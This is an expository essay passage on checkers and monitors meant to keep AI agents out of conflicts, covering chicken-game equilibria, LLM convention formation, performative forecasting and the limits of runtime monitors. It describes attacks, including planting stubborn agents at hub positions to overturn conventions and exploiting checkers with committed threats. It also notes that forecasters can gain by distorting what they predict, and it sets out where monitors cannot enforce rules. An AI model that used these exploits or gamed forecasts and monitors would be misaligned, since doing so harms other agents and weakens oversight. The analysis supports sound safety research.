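Some evidence suggests that this could work. Ni and colleagues found that forecasts helped an agent choose its moves when the model had information about what the opponents were about to do, and a copy of B might supply that information. Just knowing which model is involved can also help. In Anthropic's server experiment, copies of Mythos 5 almost always reached a truce, so an observer could have predicted one with some confidence.

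However, a copy may not behave exactly like the original. Jensen and colleagues found that models often answer the same crisis question differently when asked again. The company could run the copy many times and use the share of runs that end in a fight as a probability, but the real B might have received new instructions or information in the meantime. If B belongs to another company, its owner would have to agree to the test and has good reason to refuse, because a test that shows when B will fight can also reveal the least that B would accept.

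## When the same action can lead to peace or to conflict

If B's owner disclosed how much B would lose in a fight, the demand example would have a single answer, because A could work out how B would respond to any demand. Some disputes have no single answer even when everyone knows every payoff, because each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

### A game of chicken

Suppose A and B each want to run a long job on a shared server. At the same moment, each decides whether to go (take the whole machine) or yield. If both yield, their jobs run slowly side by side. If both go, both jobs crash.

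| | B yields | B goes |
|---|---|---|
| A yields | A 2, B 2 | A 1, B 4 |
| A goes | A 4, B 1 | A 0, B 0 |

Game theorists call this game chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. The crash is a harmful conflict because both agents prefer any of the other three results.

If A expects B to yield, it gets 4 by going and 2 by yielding, so it goes. If A expects B to go, it gets 0 by going and 1 by yielding, so it yields. The same is true of B. So there are two equilibria in which one agent goes and the other yields.

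In a third equilibrium, both agents choose at random. A is willing to do this only if going and yielding are worth the same to it. If B goes with probability $q$, that means

$$4(1-q) = 2(1-q) + q$$

which gives $q = 2/3$. The game looks the same from B's side, so A also goes with probability 2/3. They clash 4/9 of the time, and each expects a payoff of only 4/3.

Now suppose that A goes. The risk of a clash depends on which equilibrium B is following:

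| B's strategy | Risk of a clash if A goes |
|---|---|
| Yield | 0 |
| Go with probability 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Go | 1 |

In the last row, A is making a mistake, since that equilibrium requires A to yield. But A cannot tell from the payoffs which row it is in.

The agents may not be in any equilibrium. Clifton uses chicken to illustrate miscoordination, where each side goes because it thinks the other will probably swerve. In the server game, A does better by going whenever it thinks the chance that B goes is below 2/3. If each agent thinks the other is equally likely to go or yield, both go and they clash.

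### Two checkers based on equilibria

Engineers often verify a system by proving that it works whatever its surroundings do. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) gives the example of a hospital lift that must reach every requested floor even if a child keeps pressing the button for floor 1. A self-driving car could meet that standard only by staying off the road, so it makes more sense to assume that other drivers pursue their own goals rationally.

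In *Rational Verification*, Wooldridge, Gutierrez and colleagues therefore ask which properties a system has when its agents play an equilibrium. One test is whether a property holds in at least one equilibrium, and another is whether it holds in every equilibrium.

Each test suggests a checker. A permissive checker approves an action if it is safe against B's strategy in at least one equilibrium, while a strict checker requires it to be safe in every equilibrium. In the server game, the permissive checker approves both going and yielding for A, and the strict one approves only yielding.

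Neither a permissive checker nor a strict one is satisfactory. If both agents have permissive checkers, nothing stops them from both going. If both have strict checkers, they both yield and get 2 each, but either owner could get 4 by switching its checker off. If only A has a strict checker and B knows it, B goes every time, leaving A with 1.

Brice studies a different test, which fixes one actor's whole strategy and considers every rational response to it. If A is certain to go, B's only rational response is to yield, so going passes the test. This is the right answer if B sees A's move before choosing. B could threaten to go whatever A does, but once A has gone, carrying out the threat would give B 0 instead of 1. Subgame-perfect equilibria exclude such empty threats. But if A and B choose at the same time, both can pass the test by going, and then clash.

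A developer could instead ask about the system as a whole, for example whether A and B avoid a clash in every equilibrium. If they play once and cannot randomise, the answer is yes, because one agent yields in each of the two remaining equilibria. Even with this proof, the agents could still clash if each expected the other to yield.

If they play forever and care about their average payoff, the answer changes to no. Suppose they both yield in four rounds out of five and deliberately clash in the fifth, for an average of 1.6 each. If either deviates, the other goes in every later round, which limits the first player's average to 1. The pattern is pointless, but it is an equilibrium, so the property fails. A strict checker can therefore reject a system because of behaviour that nobody expects.

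### How hard the tests are to run

The server game is easy to solve by hand. *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* (Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues, 2022) examines how hard the "some equilibrium" test becomes in larger systems. It describes goals and properties in temporal logic, which uses terms such as "always" and "eventually", or in a restricted form of it. A restricted formula means that if certain things keep happening, certain others do too. For example, if B keeps releasing the server, A keeps getting a turn.

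| Agents' goals | Property to check | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal logic | Temporal logic | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Restricted form | Temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| Restricted form | Restricted form | Polynomial time if the number of agents is fixed |
| Average payoff | Temporal logic | PSPACE-complete |
| Average payoff | Restricted form | NP-complete |

In the first row, the worst-case time can grow roughly like $2^{2^n}$, where $n$ is the size of the problem. That is about 4 billion steps for $n = 5$ and 18 billion billion for $n = 6$. A PSPACE problem needs only a moderate amount of memory but may still take a very long time.

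The restricted form is less limiting than it looks. For example, a developer can use it to express "A and B never clash" by having the system permanently record the first clash.

A program runs the "every equilibrium" test by searching for one equilibrium in which the property fails. *Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) presents a tool called EVE that can run both tests. Brice proves that the test with one fixed strategy is coNP-complete when actors care about their average payoff. A single bad response is enough to reject the strategy, but no known method can quickly confirm in every case that none exists.

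For some kinds of system, no algorithm can answer a given question about equilibria in every case. Gutierrez and colleagues note that earlier work proved this for agents that cannot observe everything relevant. Brice cites a similar result for players who maximise their expected payoff and can randomise, where no algorithm can always decide whether some equilibrium gives each player a payoff in a chosen range. AI agents often have hidden information and produce variable outputs, so a general-purpose equilibrium checker for them may be impossible, though a checker for a small, fully specified game is possible.

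A strategy can also pass a test because there are no rational responses to check it against. In one of Brice's games, an actor always receives 0, yet its strategy passes a test that requires more than 1. Only subgame-perfect responses count as rational, and the other players have none to this strategy. Brice solves this by testing the strategy against responses that are as close to rational as possible.

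### How agents settle on one equilibrium

The economist Thomas Schelling suggested that people often coordinate on a *focal point*, an option that stands out to everyone. For instance, if the server displays which job arrived first, both agents may expect that job to go.

In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021), Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues point out that symmetric games, in which the players' positions are interchangeable, always have a symmetric equilibrium that can serve as a focal point. In the server game's symmetric equilibrium, the agents clash 4/9 of the time. They would do better to toss a coin that both can see and let the winner go. Each would then get 2.5 on average, and neither could gain by ignoring the coin, which makes this a correlated equilibrium.

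John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed another criterion, *risk dominance*, which is based on how much each player would lose by departing from an equilibrium alone. The two losses are multiplied, and the equilibrium with the larger product is less risky to play when the players are unsure of each other. When A goes and B yields, A would lose 2 by departing and B would lose 1, so the product is 2. The product is also 2 when B goes and A yields, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other.

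Suppose a crash also destroys B's data, so that B gets −3 from a clash instead of 0. B would then lose 4 by departing from the equilibrium in which A goes, which raises the product of the two agents' losses for that equilibrium to 8. The product for the other equilibrium is still 2, so risk dominance selects the one in which A goes. If each agent thinks the other is equally likely to go or yield, A does better by going and B does better by yielding. This avoids a clash, but it is hardly fair that B gives way because it has more to lose.

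History and communication can also settle who yields. If B yielded last week, both may expect it to yield again. Or A can announce that it will go. If B believes this, B yields, and A then has good reason to go. But B can make the same announcement. In Chupilkin's simulated games, messages made war less common but did not eliminate it.

For agents that have already made incompatible commitments, Clifton suggests a series of fallbacks. Each agent commits in advance to try a second bargaining procedure if their first positions clash, and a third if the second fails. This helps only if both agents have adopted compatible fallbacks.

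### Clashes between different ideas of fairness

A coin toss seems fair in the server game because A and B are interchangeable. Stastny and colleagues show what can go wrong when agents are not interchangeable. Suppose A and B must agree on one of two delivery schedules. The first gives A 4 and B 1, and the second gives each agent 2. If they choose different schedules, neither gets anything.

An agent that wants the highest total chooses the first schedule, because 5 is more than 4. An agent that wants to help the worse-off party chooses the second, because 2 is more than 1. A third reasonable standard is to maximise the product of the two payoffs. An agent that follows it tosses a coin between the schedules, which gives A 3 and B 1.5 on average, for a product of 4.5 instead of 4. Two agents that follow different impartial standards can therefore choose differently and end up with nothing.

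Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In games with one obvious way to cooperate, such as the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents usually cooperated. In games like the choice of schedule, they did somewhat worse even when they shared a standard of fairness, and much worse when their standards differed. In one game, agents mistook a partner's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it. A checker that looks for cheating could make the same mistake.

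The researchers then built agents that each accept a list of standards. When such an agent sees that its partner is following a different standard, it picks again from its own list before it considers punishment. In the simpler of the two games, coordination failed only when the two agents' lists shared no standard.

But flexibility makes an agent easier to exploit. If an agent accepts either standard and its partner accepts only one, the agent will end up following its partner's standard, so each developer has a reason to make its own agent stubborn. The experiments also assumed that each agent knew the other's payoffs. Without that knowledge, an agent would find it harder to tell whether its partner has a different idea of fairness or is just selfish.

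### Conventions among language models

Groups of language models can settle on a convention without anyone choosing it for them. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents each picked one of ten letters. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 otherwise. The agents could see the results of their last five turns, but they were not told in the prompt that they belonged to a group.

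The whole group came to use one letter with each of the four models tested, and did so within 15 rounds for three of the models. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The agents mostly repeated a letter that had worked and switched after a failure, which can be a bad rule for a pair. In a version with only the letters Q and M, the reported probabilities imply that two Llama 3.1 agents who met again right after their first mismatch would both switch, and so mismatch again, about 95% of the time. At a third meeting they would match about 53% of the time, because by then the model responds differently to the two letters.

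That difference also affects which letter wins. With no history, Llama 3.1 chose Q and M about equally often, but its groups favoured M, which testing one agent alone would not have revealed.

Flint Ashery and colleagues next added agents that always used the rival letter. The share of these agents needed to overturn an established convention ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the letter, compared with about 25% among people. The 2% figure came from groups of 48, so one such agent was enough.

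The threshold also depends on who meets whom. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026), the researchers used four models' recorded choice probabilities to simulate populations of up to 100,000 agents. On a network where a few agents had many more connections than the rest, the median share needed to overturn a convention was:

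- 3% if the committed agents held the best-connected positions
- 16% if they were placed at random
- 35% if they held the least-connected positions

An attacker would not have to hack anyone or send deceptive messages, only place persistent agents in the right positions.

*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) reports a different effect. When 10% of the agents were stubborn, the population's average opinion moved by at most 0.15, but agreement often broke down. With one small model, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 90.7% to 16.7%. The study measured opinions instead of a choice between two names, which may explain the difference. Either effect could cause clashes over a server. If stubborn agents spread a new rule about who goes first, agents that still follow the old rule may collide with those that follow the new one. If agreement breaks down, agents have no shared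 rule to rely on.

Naming games are easier than the game of chicken because every agent gains by matching the others, and none gains more from one letter than another. The experiments show that language models can form conventions, but they are weaker evidence that models will agree on which of them should yield.

### Assigning probabilities to the equilibria

A defender of forecasting could reply that several equilibria are just another source of uncertainty. Suppose a checker gives probability 0.5 to the equilibrium in which B yields, 0.3 to the one in which both randomise and 0.2 to the one in which B goes. If A goes, the risk of a clash is

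$$0.5 \times 0 + 0.3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.4$$

The checker can then compare this number with a limit. A itself would accept any risk below 2/3. A checker that maximised the agents' combined payoff would let A go only if the risk was below 1/6.

The arithmetic is correct, but other weights could produce any risk from 0 to 1. The payoffs do not determine the weights, so the weights have to come from experience. That is reasonable when the same agents have met many times under the same conditions, as copies of Mythos 5 did in Anthropic's server experiment. In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) used only a group's ordinary behaviour to forecast, to within one percentage point, how far committed agents would shift its average decision. However, that group appeared to have only one stable state.

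Past results do not always carry over to new conditions. Passaro and colleagues found 42 combinations of model and word pair that reached agreement in every run. In 40 of them, the same word usually won regardless of the network, but in the other two the winner depended on the network. With GPT-4o and populations of 100,000, "she" always beat "he" when any agent could meet any other, but "he" always won when each agent had only four fixed partners. A checker with weights from the first setting would have given a wrong answer with high confidence in the second.

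### Letting the rule choose

The other reply is that a checker need not predict which equilibrium the agents will play if its own rule can select one. Suppose the company that runs the server announces that the job submitted first goes, and both agents' checkers enforce this. The agent with the earlier job gets 4 by going and would get 2 by yielding. The other agent gets 1 by yielding and would get 0 by going. Neither gains by breaking the rule, so it is more stable than a rule that both must always yield. A public coin toss would be just as stable and would share the gains more evenly over time.

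This is the better reply where one company controls the platform, because both agents can look up the rule, so A doesn't have to guess what B expects. The forecast that B will yield then comes true partly because both agents rely on it. The rule must treat the two agents differently, based on information both can see, and both must know that it applies. The rule "Go if you expect the other to yield" meets none of these conditions.

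The problem can recur between companies when their checkers use different rules. If A's checker gives priority to the earlier job and B's to the more urgent one, both will let their own agents go whenever A's job is earlier and B's is more urgent. Each company may have a fair rule and good evidence that it works among its own agents. To prevent the clash, they would have to agree on a single rule or on someone to choose it, and each would prefer the rule that lets its own agent go more often.

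## When the forecast changes what it forecasts

When two agents rely on a forecast that one of them will yield, the forecast helps make itself true. A forecast can also prevent what it predicts. If a platform warns two parties that they are likely to fight, the warning can change the risk, because they may calm down or each may hurry to strike first.

### Three responses to a warning

Suppose a platform publishes a probability $p$ that two agents will fight, and both agents read it. Let $f(p)$ be the true probability of a fight once they have done so. The forecast is accurate if $f(p) = p$. Whether an accurate forecast exists depends on how the agents respond:

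| Response | True risk of a fight | Accurate forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings of 0.5 or more calm the agents | 0.7 without a warning, 0.1 with one | None |
| Warnings of 0.5 or more alarm the agents | 0.1 without a warning, 0.9 with one | 0.1 and 0.9 |
| Higher forecasts calm the agents gradually | $0.6 - 0.5p$ | 0.4 |

In the first row, a forecast of 0.7 is a warning, so it cuts the risk to 0.1. A forecast of 0.1 is not a warning, so the risk stays at 0.7. Any other forecast is also wrong, because the true risk is always 0.7 or 0.1. A forecast that makes itself false in this way is self-defeating.

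In the second row, the platform can publish 0.1 or 0.9 and be right either way, because the forecasts are self-fulfilling. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. The prediction influences whether readers withdraw their money. Under the response the paper assumes, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% would be accurate once published.

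In the third row, only 0.4 is accurate, since $0.6 - 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.4$.

The strength of such effects is hard to measure in real life. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) examines whether prediction market prices help bring about the events that traders bet on. It leaves the size of the effect open, because researchers cannot easily separate a price's influence from that of other news people receive at the same time.

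### Does an accurate forecast exist?

Economists once suspected that public forecasts of social events could not be accurate. *Reflexive Prediction*, a reply to the philosopher Roger Buck, describes their reasoning. A forecaster adjusts a forecast to allow for people's reaction, people react to the adjusted forecast, the forecaster has to adjust it again, and so on without end.

Under the third response, this process converges to 0.4. A forecaster who ignores the reaction publishes 0.6, and the true risk turns out to be 0.3. Publishing 0.3 raises the risk to 0.45, publishing 0.45 lowers it to 0.375, and publishing 0.375 raises it to 0.4125.

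Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, proved that an accurate forecast exists if people's response is continuous, meaning it has no sudden jumps. Herbert Simon proved the same for election polls that year. When the forecast is a single probability, it cannot be higher than the true risk at 0 or lower than the true risk at 1. If the true risk changes without jumps as the forecast rises from 0 to 1, the two must therefore be equal at some point. The theorem does not apply to the first response in the table because the risk jumps at 0.5.

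Jumps are likely with a conflict checker, because blocking actions above a fixed limit creates one. The theorem does not cover every economic model either. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in otherwise well-behaved economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

A forecaster can get around the jump by randomising. In the first row, the platform could publish 0.49 two thirds of the time and 0.50 otherwise. The agents would then fight half the time on average, almost exactly as forecast. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that a forecaster can efficiently find a randomised forecast of this kind however people respond. Such a forecast passes any statistical test that treats nearly equal forecasts alike.

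But 70% of the forecasts of 0.49 precede a fight, compared with 10% of the forecasts of 0.50. The platform's forecasts are right on average, but each one is far from the actual rate of fights. Perdomo also shows that such a forecast can explain none of the variation in outcomes, even when a simple forecast of 0 or 1 would have been right 99% of the time.

### Accurate forecasts and fewer fights

A platform meant to reduce conflict should not choose its forecasts for accuracy alone. With the second response, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are equally accurate, but 0.9 leads to nine times as many fights. With the first response, a warning of 0.7 is inaccurate but useful, because it cuts the risk to 0.1. But if agents notice that fights happen less often than forecast, they may stop heeding the warnings, and the risk would return to 0.7.

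The platform could avoid the false statement by publishing two numbers, 0.7 if the agents carry on as they are and 0.1 if they take care. But it would have to know how the agents will respond, and it would still have to decide which number to act on.

Rewarding a forecaster for accuracy can make its forecasts less accurate when they affect the result. A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that an honest probability earns the best average score, as long as the forecast does not affect the result. One such rule penalizes a forecast by the squared difference between it and the result, counting a fight as 1 and peace as 0. With the third response, the accurate forecast of 0.4 has an average penalty of 0.24. A forecast of 0.425 lowers the true risk to 0.3875 and the average penalty to 0.23875, so the forecaster gains a little by exaggerating the risk.

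In the bank example, the gain is larger and the result is worse. An honest forecast of 10% or 90% has an average penalty of 0.09. If the newspaper announces that a run is certain, the announcement makes a run 94.6% likely. The average penalty then falls to 0.054, so a forecaster trained to minimise it would bring about the run.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that if there are only two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence has a known limit, a better scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to accurate as desired. Such a rule is impractical because it has to make accuracy matter far more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee this level of accuracy. The researchers suggest training the forecaster to match the results of earlier forecasts, without rewarding it for changing those results.

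### What happens when the model is retrained

Developers usually update a model by training it on recent data. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies what happens when the model has influenced those data. In one example, a bank predicts that a customer has a high risk of default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely.

Let $\theta$ stand for the settings of a model and $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution of data that appears after the developer puts it to use. The loss $\ell(z;\theta)$ measures the model's error on a case $z$. A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that it produced:

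$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A developer who retrains a stable model on its own data gets the same model back. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest average error when one judges every model on the data which that model would itself produce:

$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

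Neither stability nor optimality implies the other. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* that a developer can confirm a model is stable by looking only at the data it produced. To confirm that it is optimal, the developer must compare it with every alternative on the data each would produce. For a conflict checker, that could mean provoking fights to learn how people respond. "Optimal" also refers only to the chosen loss. If the loss measures forecasting errors, the optimal model is the most accurate one, which may not be the one that leads to the fewest fights.

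Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and curved enough and people respond weakly enough. The exact condition is $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, $\gamma$ is the minimum curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. For a single published probability with squared loss, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are equal, so raising the forecast by 0.1 must move the true risk by less than 0.1.

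The third response meets this condition because the risk moves by half as much as the forecast. The first does not, and if the platform always publishes the latest observed risk, the forecast alternates between 0.7 and 0.1 forever.

According to *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026), when people respond strongly to forecasts, finding a single stable model becomes as hard as finding equilibria in general games, for which no efficient method is known. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this difficulty by keeping every successive model and choosing one at random for each forecast. This mixture becomes stable however people respond, provided the training method does about as well in the long run as the best fixed model would have done on the same data.

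With the first response, the platform could retrain on its whole record instead of only the latest result. Its forecasts would then stop swinging between extremes and settle close to 0.5, sometimes just above and sometimes just below, but they would be no more informative than a coin toss.

Forecasters can also make one another's forecasts wrong. Suppose A's and B's owners each publish a forecast, and the true risk is $0.6 - 0.5(p_A + p_B)$. If both publish 0.6, the risk falls to 0. If both then publish 0, it returns to 0.6, and the cycle repeats, even though 0.3 would be accurate for both. If each owner moves their forecast halfway towards the latest result, both reach 0.3 in one step. Piliouras and Yu (2022), in *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, prove that when forecasters of the same outcome make updates that are too large, their forecasts can become unstable and even chaotic, while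 smaller updates can lead to a stable and optimal result. Farina and Perdomo's method extends to several forecasters if each uses a suitable training method.

### A blocked action leaves no evidence

Blocking an action changes the outcome more than any warning does. If a checker stops A from demanding 75 units, nobody finds out whether B would have fought.

The effect on later training depends on how the developer records the blocked action. Suppose 100 demands each have a true risk of 0.4 of leading to a fight, and the checker blocks anything above 0.3. It correctly blocks all 100, and no fights follow. If the developer records these as demands without a fight, the retrained checker will treat such demands as safe. It will let the next 100 through, about 40 of them will lead to fights, and after more training it will block such demands again. The checker alternates for the same reason as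 the platform in the table's first row.

The developer could instead leave blocked demands out of the training data, but then the data would correct only the checker's underestimates of risk. If the checker underestimates a risk, it allows the action, and the resulting fights appear in the record. If it overestimates a risk, it blocks the action, and no evidence ever shows that the action was harmless. Over time, the mistakes that remain are mostly unnecessary blocks.

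One remedy is to let a few blocked actions through at random. If the checker releases 5% of them, the developer can count each released action 20 times in training to represent all the blocked ones. In the example, this would cause about two fights for every 100 demands that the checker would otherwise have stopped. That may be acceptable for learning about sales emails, but not about military attacks. For attacks, the developer would have to rely on simulations or on tests with copies of the other agent, which may not respond as the real one would.

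Even a warning can distort the data used for later training. Schools in Wisconsin use predictions to decide which students need help to graduate, and Farina and Perdomo cite evidence that the chance of graduating jumps at the cutoff for this help. A model trained on these results without a record of who received help could wrongly classify students just below the cutoff as not at risk.

### An early field test

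In *Thread With Caution* (2022), Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil tested warnings in real arguments. They built ConvoWizard, a browser extension for the Reddit debate forum ChangeMyView. When a user starts to reply, a model estimates the risk that the conversation will turn uncivil, and the extension displays a warning if the score is above 0.55. It then rescores the draft every five seconds and shows whether the reply is likely to raise or lower the tension.

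In the first phase, 47 people used the extension for 30 days and answered a survey. Fourteen people completed the second phase, which lasted 60 days and in which the extension randomly switched its warnings on or off for each discussion. The researchers then compared 334 pairs of replies. Both replies in a pair came from the same person in conversations of similar estimated risk, one with warnings on and one with them off.

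The warnings had small effects in conversations that the model rated as risky:

- Users spent an average of 189.5 seconds on a draft with warnings and 174.2 seconds without.
- Drafts tended to become slightly less risky as users wrote, by the model's own estimate, while drafts without warnings became slightly riskier.
- The share of sentences that were questions rose from 15.3% to 20.4%, and the share of comments that counted as formal rose from 81.8% to 87.1%.

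In the survey, 54.3% said the warnings had kept them out of fights. More participants complained of false alarms (61.7%) than of missed tension (34.1%).

The fall in estimated risk is weak evidence that the drafts became less provocative. The same model produced the warnings and scored the drafts, so users could lower the score by learning which wording raised it. One participant wrote, "I kept rewording my reply until it stopped showing up orange." Another avoided words that seemed to trigger the tool, whether or not the message was confrontational. The changes in questions and formality do not depend on the model's score, but they are only indirect signs of civility. Chang and colleagues did not measure whether the later conversations stayed civil, and their volunteers probably cared more about civility than most users do.

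The volunteers wanted to avoid quarrels. But the researchers recognised that trolls could use the same warnings to learn which comments cause the most trouble, so they admitted only people with a history of taking part in the forum.

Forecasts can also go to moderators instead of users. Schluger, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Proactive Moderation of Online Discussions*, showed Wikipedia moderators a prototype that identifies conversations at risk of turning into personal attacks. They warn that moderators could misuse it by shutting down conversations or blaming participants based only on a prediction. Anyone could then get a discussion closed just by making it look likely to turn hostile.

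### Gaining a veto by threatening to fight

This problem is more serious for a checker that blocks actions automatically. Suppose A's checker allows only demands that are unlikely to lead to a fight. Normally A would demand 55 units and B would keep 45. But B announces that it will fight unless it keeps at least 90. If the checker treats this threat as credible, A can demand no more than 10, and B doubles its share without a fight.

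A more careful checker would calculate what B gains by carrying out the threat. Even a low-cost B expects only 40 from fighting and would rather keep 45, so the checker can dismiss the threat as a bluff. But B's owner could program B to fight whenever it is left with less than 90. The forecast of a fight would then be correct, and the checker would block the demand for 55.

Without the checker, this commitment would not get B its 90 units, because A would rather demand 55 and be attacked, which is worth 40 to A, than settle for 10. By ruling out that choice, the checker makes the commitment profitable for B. The checker may also have learned from records made when nobody had a reason to commit, so it would underestimate how often such threats occur once other agents know about it.

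In American free-speech law, a heckler's veto occurs when the authorities silence a speaker because the audience may turn violent. Courts usually, but not always, try to prevent this. In *Terminiello v. Chicago* (1949), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a man whose speech had drawn an angry crowd, because the jury could have convicted him merely for stirring people to anger. Two years later, in *Feiner v. New York*, the Court upheld the conviction of a street speaker who had ignored police requests to stop as his audience grew restless.

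A third case is closer to a conflict checker. In *Forsyth County v. Nationalist Movement* (1992), the Court struck down a rule that let a county official charge marchers more if policing them was likely to cost more. The official had to forecast how hostile the onlookers would be, and the marchers had to pay for the policing that hostility would require.

### Remedies and their costs

A checker could ignore threats that the other side has no right to make, as when a bully threatens a woman for leaving her house. If A is entitled to half of the units, the checker would approve A's demand for 50 whatever B threatens. This rule depends on what each side is entitled to, as the test of blame does, and it will sometimes lead to a fight. A city can send police to protect an unpopular speaker, but an AI agent may have nobody to protect it.

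Ignoring threats only some of the time may not deter them. Suppose B's owner can commit B to fight for 90 units, and the checker ignores the commitment with probability $r$. A low-cost B then gets 90 if the checker gives way and 40 if it does not, for an average of

$$90(1 - r) + 40r = 90 - 50r$$

This is more than the 45 that B would get without a threat unless $r$ is above 0.9. For a high-cost B, which gets only 20 from a fight, the threshold is about 0.64. A bluff is even harder to deter, because a bluffing B can still accept 45 if the checker ignores the threat.

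A developer might make an exception for threats of extreme harm, since going ahead could be disastrous, but this gives the veto to whoever can make the worst threat. Keeping the checker secret would make it harder to exploit, although B could still discover it by issuing threats and watching how A responds. Secrecy also loses the advantage of a public rule, which is that both agents know who should yield.

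The company that runs the platform could punish threats, for example by suspending the agent that makes them. But a threat can also be a truthful warning that helps A avoid a fight, and punishing every threat would discourage B from giving that warning when it has little to lose from a fight. If the company punished no threats, B would be free to bluff when it has a lot to lose.

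## What a runtime monitor can and cannot decide

A company that wants to punish threats needs a program that detects them while the agents run. A runtime monitor can do this if someone can describe a threat precisely enough. No monitor can check some other rules against conflict, because one run of a system doesn't provide enough information to tell whether the system follows them. Computer scientists have worked out these limits, mostly by studying computer security.

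### Traces, safety and liveness

A trace is the sequence of states or events that a system produces as it runs. "A demands 75, B accepts" is one trace of the demand example, and "A demands 75, B fights" is another. A trace property is the set of traces that a rule allows. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe two basic kinds:

- A safety property requires that some bad thing never happens, for example that A never threatens B. The bad thing must be visible after a finite time, and nothing that happens later can undo it.
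- A liveness property requires that some good thing happens eventually, for example that A answers B's offer. However long B has waited, an answer could still come, so no finite record proves a breach.

Every trace property combines a safety property with a liveness property.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and halt the program before a forbidden one. He showed that it can enforce only safety properties:

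1. The monitor sees a single run, so the policy must judge each run by itself.
2. The monitor cannot see the future. If a run breaks the policy so far, the monitor must halt it, even if later steps would have put things right. The policy therefore cannot allow later steps to excuse an earlier breach.
3. The monitor must reject a bad run after a finite number of steps.

A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property. One of Schneider's examples forbids a program from sending messages after it has read a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it halts the program if it tries to send a message in the second state.

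*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves a similar limit for AI agents whose actions are irreversible. Suppose a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. If a monitor allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, but if it blocks the payment, it may stop one that the user was about to confirm. A more powerful monitor could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives. A platform could likewise hold A's demand until A has written a compromise offer, and then deliver both.

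### Satisfied, violated or not yet known

Some monitors only report. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) gives such a monitor three possible verdicts. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation of the run would satisfy the rule, "violated" if none would, and "not yet known" otherwise.

Under the rule that A must not attack unless B has attacked first, the verdict is "violated" if A attacks first. If B attacks first, the verdict is "satisfied", because nothing A does afterwards can break the rule. While neither has attacked, the verdict is "not yet known".

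A property is monitorable if a definite verdict remains possible whatever has happened so far. All safety properties are monitorable, and so are some others. The rule that A and B eventually make up after every quarrel is not monitorable. A monitor can never report that the rule has been broken, because A and B could still make up after their current quarrel. It can never report that the rule has been satisfied either, because they could later start a quarrel that never ends.

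In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart split this verdict into "possibly violated" and "possibly satisfied", so the monitor can show a warning for as long as a quarrel is open. A deadline helps more, because if A and B must make up within a day and don't, the monitor can report a definite breach when the day ends.

### Hostile acts and fights

"A commits no listed hostile act" is a safety property, and a monitor can enforce it if all of A's actions pass through the monitor. *VIGIL* (2026) describes a monitor that enforces rules of this kind on AI agents' tool calls, such as a rule that allows an action only after a required check. Monitors can also read the messages agents send one another. Engelmann, Panisson and colleagues built a hospital bed-allocation system, described in *RV4JaCa* (2022), in which a monitor compares each message with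 the agreed protocol and warns the agents involved if the message breaks it.

These guarantees depend on the monitor recognising the forbidden act. It can check exactly whether a payment exceeds a spending cap, but deciding whether a message contains a threat takes a judge that makes mistakes. The developer has to choose between missing more threats and blocking more harmless messages. Ray adds that error rates measured without the monitor may not hold once blocking changes what the agent tries next.

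"No fight ever follows" is a safety property too, but a monitor that controls only A cannot enforce it. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) explains why by distinguishing actions that a monitor can prevent from actions that it can only observe. Suppose a system must deliver an item within three time units of a request. A monitor cannot enforce this deadline, because it can observe time passing but cannot stop it. It can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failure, because it can block the logins even though it cannot prevent the failure.

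A's monitor cannot block B's attack, just as it cannot stop the clock. Once the demand has gone out, blocking A's own moves does not help. The verdict is "not yet known" until B attacks, and then it is "violated". *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) states the same restriction for AI safeguards in general, which can suppress only events that the system controls.

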